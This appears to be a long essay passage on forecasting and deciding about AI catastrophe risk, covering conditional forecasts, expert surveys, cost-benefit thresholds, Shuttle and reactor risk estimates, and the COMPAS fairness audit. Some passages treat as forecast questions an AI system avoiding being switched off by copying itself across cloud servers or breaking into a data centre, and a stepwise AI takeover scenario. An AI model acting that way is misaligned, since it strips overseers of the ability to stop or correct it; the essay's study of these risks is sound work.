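| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card at a much higher rate should take Yudkowsky's side even if she thinks AI is harmless. Caplan also had to consider whether Yudkowsky would pay. At an interest rate of 2%, a 10% chance of default lowers Caplan's break-even probability from 35% to 28%. So a bet like this shows only which side of some threshold each person's estimate is on, and outsiders can't calculate the threshold without knowing how the bettors value money and how much they trust each other.

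The method works worst for small probabilities. Before interest, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance should be willing to take $100 now and repay about $101 later. But raising the annual interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point increases the fair repayment after 13 years by about 1.3%, which is more than the extinction risk adds. The pessimist also benefits only by spending the money early, because savings will be worthless to him if extinction happens.

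### Events that should change a forecaster's mind

Forecasters can also name earlier events that would make them revise their estimates. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers asked them for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability, then turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

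These estimates have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a worried forecaster gives extinction a 25% chance. She thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening, and that she would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which matches her original estimate. If it had come to 15%, anyone could show today that her numbers contradict each other.

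McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by how much a forecaster expected to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what she would learn by being told whether AI causes extinction. The question in the example would score about 5%. A question about a shocking event gets a low rating if she thinks the event will almost certainly not happen. The best question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, scored 6.3%, while the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

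The next best question, at 3.6%, would resolve by 2030. It covers several ways AI systems might take over decisions about people's lives. For example, it resolves yes if AI systems keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, which a journalist could check without knowing anything about superintelligence.

The ratings come from eight people making difficult forecasts very quickly, and the ratings measure what these forecasters expect to learn. Until the questions resolve, we won't know whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Even then, the outcome tests only some of the numbers. If the reassuring event in the example happens, we can score the forecaster's 20%, but we still won't know whether 6.2% is the right probability of extinction afterwards.

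In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used the same idea with people who disagreed strongly. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls, which some participants in the 2022 tournament had wished for. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

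The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Under one criterion, a collapse counts if the human population stays below one million for at least a million years, so survivors couldn't settle the question in any useful time.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe | At the start | At the end |
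|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The worried participants' estimates fell a little, but not necessarily because the sceptics persuaded them. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

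One of the best indicators they found was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could operate independently and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. People could still argue over the answer, because "avoid being switched off" could describe a system that rents servers from several cloud companies and survives if one of them deletes its copy, or one that breaks into a secure data centre to keep running, which would be much harder.

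The 5% applies to a single question. Several questions together might settle more, and the participants may have missed a better one. But much of their disagreement was about matters unlikely to be settled by 2030, such as how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society will respond to the danger. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. So the large gap for 2100 partly reflects disagreement about how soon things could go wrong and how badly.

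Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This makes sense if the peers respond to new evidence, but if they mostly respond to one another, relying on their changes of mind has the same weakness as a tournament in which everyone starts from the last published median.

### Smaller disasters as a test of larger ones

If AI never causes a disaster that kills a hundred people, we might reasonably become less worried about one that kills a billion. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Narayanan advises, asked about both kinds of disaster in its ninth survey, run from May 19 to June 10, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The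 median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

Experts thought that if such an event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives roughly a 16% chance of the event by that year, so if nothing has happened by then, we will have learned only a little about whether 62% was too high.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years. The experts gave one estimate for a world where AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares their median estimates with AIRO's AI-generated forecasts for a disaster of about the same size.

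| Probability that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO | under 0.5% | under 5% | |

At most one of the two rows of LEAP forecasts can apply. If AI progress is rapid, nobody will find out what would have happened if it had been slow. The claim that rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely will therefore remain untested, even if everyone survives.

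The smaller event is also a weak test of the larger one. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the 50 deaths that would count as a major harm event. In the invented asteroid example, impacts with ten times the energy are ten times rarer. If AI disasters followed that pattern, the experts' 62% for the smaller event by 2050 would imply a chance of less than 1 in 10 million for the larger one. They gave it between 1% and 5%, so they must think AI disasters follow a very different pattern, or that the largest ones have separate causes.

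In their written explanations, the panel's forecasters gave different causes for the smaller and larger events. They most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer power-station accidents than expected would be good news, but weak evidence about whether people could control a superintelligent system.

AIRO partly fills the gap between the two sizes. Harford describes a series of forecasts that starts with disasters that cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people and goes up to the death of 10% of the world's population. If AIRO turned out to have greatly overestimated the likelihood of thousand-death disasters, we would have some reason to distrust its estimate for the next size up, and a weaker reason to distrust its estimate for the largest. But the forecasters would still have to judge how much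 a smaller disaster should change the estimate for a larger one, and AI systems may be bad at this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones.

The wording of a question can decide how it resolves even when everyone agrees about what happened. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Most people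 who had predicted a government crackdown would probably have felt they were right.

### A survey of 24 risks by 2030

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put ethics and safety concerns on the same scale. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The experts rated risks in their own areas of expertise. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

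The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. This figure fell to 12% in a scenario where governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, but the experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm.

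Fairness audits also cover two of those risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey's web page, calls them "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and "unequal performance across groups". The experts therefore gave discrimination by AI at least a 1-in-20 chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with sensible precautions.

The survey sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the tournament does. It counts over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or a "civilizational-scale" harm to something intangible, such as privacy or democracy. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally bad values a life at $100,000. The paper's summary of the scale also leaves a gap between "severe" financial losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start above $100 billion.

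Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they rated the same risk.

The survey also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported medians. This may partly explain why the survey's 21.5% for a single risk by 2030 exceeds the roughly 16% that LEAP's answers imply by 2031 for any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The survey also counted intangible harms.

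We can't add the 24 risks together to get an overall probability either, because one disaster could fall under several headings. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

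By 2031 people should be able to resolve some of these forecasts. Governments count deaths and insurers count losses, so a $300 billion cyberattack would resolve the forecast for cyberattacks if investigators could show that the attackers had used AI. Slow harms are harder to resolve. Suppose hospitals use a system that underestimates how ill patients from some ethnic groups are. To show that it has killed a million people, researchers would have to estimate how many more patients would have lived if the system had treated everyone equally. Nobody can observe that number directly, just as nobody can observe the effects of Covid-19 policies that the US never adopted.

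Financial losses from discrimination might be easier to estimate. If biased hiring tools cost ten million workers $10,000 each, the total would be $100 billion, and economists could debate that figure using pay records. But the survey also counts harm to human rights, and it defines its thresholds for intangible harms in words rather than numbers. Even if auditors knew how every employer's system had treated every applicant, somebody would still have to decide whether the harm to human rights was on a civilisational scale.

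## Deciding before any outcome is known

A finance minister drawing up next year's budget can't wait until 2031, let alone 2100, to see which forecasts were right. If she pays for a precaution against AI catastrophe, the money may be wasted, and if she doesn't, the country carries the risk for another year. Defenders of the forecasts say that she is judging the odds either way, even if she doesn't say so. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, wrote that any choice of priorities "will reflect a decision about likelihood".

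### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose a precaution costs C and reduces the probability p of a loss L by a fraction r. The expected loss falls from pL to (1 − r)pL, so the precaution saves rpL on average. It is worth the money if

rpL > C, or p > C / (rL).

If a measure costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth, the threshold at which it breaks even is a chance of $10 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion), or 1%. The measure saves $50 billion on average if the chance of the loss is 5%, but only $1 billion if it is 0.1%.

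A minister who accepts these figures and still refuses the measure is acting as if the chance were below 1%. But she may not accept them. If she thinks the measure would cut the chance by only a hundredth, her threshold is 10%. If she instead expects the loss in 50 years and discounts future money at 3% a year, her threshold is about 4.4%. So nobody can infer her p from her refusal, or work out from p(doom) what she should do, without knowing the other figures. Another reader of the newsletter complained that policymakers need to know what a proposed measure would change, and can't learn that from a probability of doom alone.

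The threshold also shows which disagreements matter. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This table tests that claim on the $10 trillion loss, assuming each measure cuts the chance of the loss by a tenth.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Worth it at 2%? | Worth it at 17%? |
|---|---|---|---|
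| $1 billion | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| $10 billion | 1% | yes | yes |
| $100 billion | 10% | no | yes |
| $300 billion | 30% | no | no |

The two forecasters need to settle their dispute only if somebody proposes the $100 billion measure. Even public estimates that are far apart can lead to the same decision. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Amodei at 10–25%, and both would buy the $10 billion measure. The sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 project, however, at 0.12% and 20%, would be on opposite sides of a 1% threshold.

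### Why act on a subjective probability?

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, that people act on subjective probabilities all the time. Anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the odds at which a person would bet on it, and he pointed out that someone whose odds break the laws of probability can lose whatever happens. A traveller who pays £60 for a bet that returns £100 if her train is late, and another £60 for a bet that returns £100 if it isn't, spends £120 and gets back £100 either way.

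The statistician Leonard Savage started from choices instead of bets. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he listed conditions that consistent preferences should meet. One of them, the sure-thing principle, is that if you would choose A over B on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, you should choose A before you find out. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions, even without having seen any frequencies, chooses as if she gave every event a probability and picked the option with the best expected result.

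Ramsey and Savage give a good answer to people who say a probability without frequencies is meaningless. But consistency is a very weak requirement, as Kadane said of Dawid's coherent forecasters. Savage also meant his theory for "small worlds", limited problems where a person can list the possible outcomes in advance. He thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life that way, and nobody can list the possible outcomes of a century of AI policy either.

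Two ministers can also agree on a probability but have good reasons to act differently. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish a probability from the confidence people should have in it, which depends on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how far new information might move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite them in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that the evidence for AI extinction forecasts is poor and that reasonable people disagree widely about them.

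The minister may be able to wait, so it matters how much new information could change the estimate. Suppose one adviser is sure that the chance of the $10 trillion loss is 1%, and another thinks 0.01% and 2% are equally likely. The $10 billion measure roughly breaks even for both. But if research could show the second adviser which figure is right, he would buy the measure at 2%, for an average gain of $10 billion, and skip it at 0.01%. Before he knows the answer, that research is worth nearly $5 billion to him, provided it arrives in time. It is worth nothing to the first adviser because he is already sure of the chance.

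### When nobody can defend a single number

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a choice in which sensible people seem not to assign a single probability to each outcome. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they give black a probability of less than a third. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they give yellow less than a third. But black and yellow together make up two-thirds of the balls, so their probabilities can't both be less than a third. Under Savage's theory, this pair of preferences is a mistake. Other theorists think people can reasonably prefer odds they know to odds they don't, and these theorists represent ignorance by a set of probabilities.

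Suppose the minister's advisers will say only that the chance of the $10 trillion loss is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%.

| Chance of the loss | Average saving | Net gain from the $10 billion measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | −$9 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | 0 |
| 5% | $50 billion | $40 billion |

If the minister buys only what is worth its price at every probability in the range, she does not buy the measure. If she judges each option by the probability that makes it look worst, she uses 5% and buys it. She also buys it if she wants to limit her regret, because buying could turn out to be up to $9 billion worse than refusing, while refusing could turn out to be up to $40 billion worse than buying.

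A minister who ignores probabilities and chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome would refuse the measure, because it makes the disaster less likely without ruling it out. The worst outcome with the measure is that the disaster happens anyway and the country has also spent $10 billion, which is worse than the disaster alone. If the measure did rule out the disaster, she would pay almost $10 trillion for it, even to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. People who call for worst-case thinking about AI rarely have either decision in mind.

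The range still comes from somebody's judgement. If the advisers had said 0.1% to 0.5%, the minister would have refused the measure under all of these rules. If she judges each option by the probability that makes it look worst, a single alarmed adviser can determine her decision by raising the top of the range.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He gives the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and that at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, the Belief and the upper figure, 4/6, the Plausibility. The gap between them is due to your ignorance of the other three sides.

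An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% chance could have a Belief of 0.25 and a Plausibility of 0.25, or a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. Lohn is right that a policymaker would want to know which. But ignorance makes almost anything plausible, so someone who knows that little about AI should probably also find it highly plausible that *restricting* AI leads to catastrophe, for example by handing the lead to a reckless government. The result also depends on the analyst's choices. When Lohn combines the opinions of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, the resulting Belief is 0.32 if he treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance. If he treats them as certainty that no catastrophe will occur, it is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the formula.

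Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the problem by choosing policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". If the $10 billion measure also prevented $8 billion in losses from ordinary hacking, its threshold would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and with $10 billion of side benefits it would pay for itself at any probability. Measures that pay for themselves this way are the easiest to defend, but a government that buys only those is treating the probability of catastrophe as zero when it judges any other measure. It would refuse the original measure, without the side benefits, even if the chance of losing $10 trillion were 50%.

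Even cheap precautions supported by good estimates can go unfunded. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic killing 50 to 80 million people and wiping out nearly 5% of the world economy. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Worldwide, that is around $12 billion a year, compared with a loss of more than $4 trillion. Preparation that halved the damage would pay for itself if such a pandemic struck about once every two centuries, even before counting deaths. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that expert panels had made since 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of calculation for pandemics but reject it for extinction from AI.

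### Reasons that the public can examine

One of their arguments against it is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A driver who resents a speed limit can ask how many people die at higher speeds, but experts have no comparable evidence to offer a programmer who may not publish her model because they give extinction a 3% chance. The ban would also burden her far more than most voters, and the threshold rule considers only the total burden, not how it is distributed.

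The philosopher Huw Price puts the burden of proof on the other side in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts, which accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

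Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI policy to a court, and Price compares it to an emergency room. Which comparison fits better depends on the proposed policy, just as a doctor needs far less evidence to order a heart trace than to open somebody's chest. Price is mainly criticising the journal *Nature* for dismissing talk of extinction as fearmongering, and his argument works well for research and monitoring, which place few restrictions on anyone. It doesn't justify a ban, because a mistaken ban would also do a lot of harm.

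Some forecasters ask Narayanan and Kapoor to put numbers on their own claims, such as how much restrictions would raise the risk of extinction and which range of estimates a policy has to suit. A number would at least let others notice when it changes. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. An official could have used that rise without waiting for the outcome. But those forecasters had plenty of news about the crisis and many earlier wars to compare it with, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of that kind.

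Aryeh Englander, commenting on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, accepted that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also do some good if it is high. Another reader used the essay's alien example against it. If a spaceship full of giant aliens landed, nobody could calculate p(doom), but people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until somebody understood them. A third pointed out that uncertainty about the risk does not lower the cost of restrictions, which may be enormous.

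Ignorance about the risk therefore weakens both the claim that restrictions are needed and the claim that they are needless. Narayanan and Kapoor can still put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. That is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Stakes that swamp the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that when the stakes are huge, a tiny probability can determine policy. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God however unlikely he is to exist, because an eternity in hell would be infinitely bad. In the threshold C / (rL), a larger L makes the threshold smaller. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives AIRO's figure for a billion deaths by 2030 as under 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold for the $10 billion measure. But if each life is valued at just $1 million,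 the loss is $1,000 trillion and the threshold falls to 0.01%, so a figure of "less than 0.5%" could be above or below it. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the threshold so small that no forecaster could claim the probability is below it.

With stakes like that, the same arithmetic can support opposite policies. If a ban on advanced AI might lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, the benefit is immense. But the ban might also raise the risk by as much, perhaps by driving research into secret laboratories, which would be equally harmful. Whether to support the ban depends on which effect is larger, and nobody can measure either.

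Price answers that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". People do claim such probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the claims have any basis, and anyone can escape the comparison with Pascal by naming a bigger number. A better answer is to leave out unborn generations, as the $10 trillion case does. Its threshold is 1%, and we act on much smaller probabilities elsewhere. As one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor remarked, nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power station to have a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking.

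### The Space Shuttle

NASA had to decide whether each Space Shuttle was safe to launch without knowing how often shuttles fail. After Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman looked into the agency's estimates. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

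The difference was large enough to change a decision. Suppose that losing a shuttle and its crew costs $5 billion, and that waiting for warmer weather costs $1 million and halves the risk. Waiting is then worthwhile if the risk of loss is above $1 million / (0.5 × $5 billion), or 1 in 2,500, which lies between the managers' estimate and the engineers'. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued for hours that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their own managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

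NASA flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight had been 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the Challenger disaster, which may have made them more pessimistic, so the 110 later flights are a fairer test. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 67% by the engineers' estimate and 0.1% by the managers'. NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, but if anything this would make the engineers' estimate too high for the later flights, and it doesn't justify the managers' estimate.

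People had reason to doubt the managers before these losses. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that careful selection and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100. Hot gas had also eroded the seals on earlier shuttle flights. Officials were reassured that the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the point of failure, which they called a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals weren't designed to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood them.

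Estimates of the main engines' failure rate varied as widely as many estimates of AI risk, from 1 in 100,000 (NASA's management) to 1 or 2 in 100 (an independent engineer). Feynman could judge between them because the engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously some 16 times. There have also been warning signs with AI, such as the hack of Hugging Face's servers that Harford mentions, but nobody knows how many hacks to expect for each catastrophe. Price points out that NASA also had institutions for hearing the engineers' advice, though these institutions failed, and that the engineers had designed the part they were worried about.

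### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the risk of an accident that no American power station had yet had. The researchers diagrammed everything that would have to go wrong for a reactor's core to melt, then calculated the probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. If a main pump fails to start once in 1,000 times and its backup once in 100, both should fail once in 100,000 times, as long as nothing disables them together. The study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

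In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, and two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

American reactors have now run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years with that one core melt. At the study's rate, there was about a 22% chance of at least one, so the American record is compatible with the estimate. Reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which should have produced one accident. There have been three major ones: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The chance of three or more is about 8%. (The total would be higher if it counted each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima, or small fuel melts at some early plants.)

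So the study may have underestimated the risk by a factor of about three, while NASA's managers underestimated theirs by a factor of about 1,500. The factor of three is uncertain because the study examined American reactor designs and Chernobyl's was Soviet. At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled the backup generators of several reactors at once. Multiplying failure rates as if they were independent can understate the risk of such simultaneous failures.

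### When the calculation itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a careful calculation of a tiny risk may be far too low. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

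If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000, the second part of the formula is one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they checked them all as closely as the top journals do. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time they administer drugs, although lives depend on it. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues offer their figure only as an example.

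*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A physicist had spoken of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in anyone's physics is vastly greater. A second, independent argument helps, because if each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For the collider, physicists could point out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it.

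Allowing for error also lowers very high estimates. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance that all goes well. If his reasoning has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, his estimate should be about 90%. Estimates in the middle hardly change. In one of Ord and colleagues' examples, the correction might turn 10% into 10.001%, which won't matter to a minister whose threshold is 1%.

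Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so anyone who makes this correction has to finish with a guess. Rasmussen had to guess about reactors too, but he had much less to guess. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers, who put the risk from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000, split an AI takeover into five steps, much as Rasmussen split up a core melt. He gave a 95% chance that somebody builds human-level AI, 65% that powerful agents arrive before it becomes easy to control them, 20% that control then fails, 50% that such systems are able to take over, and 15% that no friendly AI stops them. The product is about 0.9%, just under the threshold for the $10 billion measure. Someone who doubled the 20% and the 15% would get 3.7% and pay for the measure.

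An engineer who doubts a pump's failure rate can test more pumps, but the reader had no similar way to test his 20% estimate. He lowered his final answer a hundredfold, partly because predictions of an AI takeover reminded him of doomsday cults. Another reader objected that there are many routes to disaster, and that multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route leaves out the others. Rasmussen's team had the same problem, but they could use the power station's plans to look for other routes.

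## Outcome labels and error rates in a fairness audit

Auditors of a system already in use can count its past errors instead of imagining how it might go wrong. They must first decide whose records to use, how long to follow each person and what to call an error. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made these decisions in *Machine Bias*, the best-known fairness audit so far. Their article for the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe sells and American courts used to predict crime. They concluded that the software was "biased against blacks".

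### From court records to a headline

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains each step of the analysis. The journalists used Florida's public records law to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release while they await trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

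The journalists then needed to know who had reoffended. Nobody has a list of everyone who commits a crime, so they used a new arrest as a proxy label. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted an arrest if it was for a new crime and came within two years of the COMPAS assessment, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The two-year limit came from Northpointe's guide to what the score predicts.

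They also had to reduce ten possible scores to two categories. They treated every score above 4 as "higher risk" because the guide says supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Finally, they removed people with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
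|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher score. It is 805 / (990 + 805), or 44.8%, for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. It is 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. So among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher score from COMPAS, and among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to get a low score. These figures are the main evidence for the headline.

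Some critics thought the cut-off was too low. When the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more as higher risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio rose from about two to about three, so the same change could support either critics or defenders of COMPAS, depending on the measure used.

Longer criminal histories don't fully explain the gap either. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.72.

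### The same errors with different denominators

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased, using the same records as ProPublica. It argues that a fair score should satisfy *predictive parity*, which means that people with higher scores reoffend equally often whatever their race. The measure for this is the *positive predictive value*, the share of people with a higher score who had a new arrest. It was 63.0% for Black defendants and 59.1% for white defendants.

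ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. COMPAS gave a higher score to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. ProPublica divided the 805 by all 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest and got 44.8%. Northpointe's method divides the 805 by all 2,174 Black defendants with a higher score, which gives 37.0%. For white defendants, 349 such mistakes give 23.5% by ProPublica's method and 40.9% by Northpointe's. COMPAS therefore looks much harsher on Black defendants by ProPublica's method, but slightly harsher on white defendants by Northpointe's.

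| Disparity metric | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a higher score | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Share of all predictions that were correct | 63.8% | 67.0% |

A judge who has just read a defendant's score may care most about the positive predictive value, because she wants to know how likely he is to reoffend given that score. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend may care more about the false positive rate, because he wants to know how likely he is to get a score that keeps him in jail.

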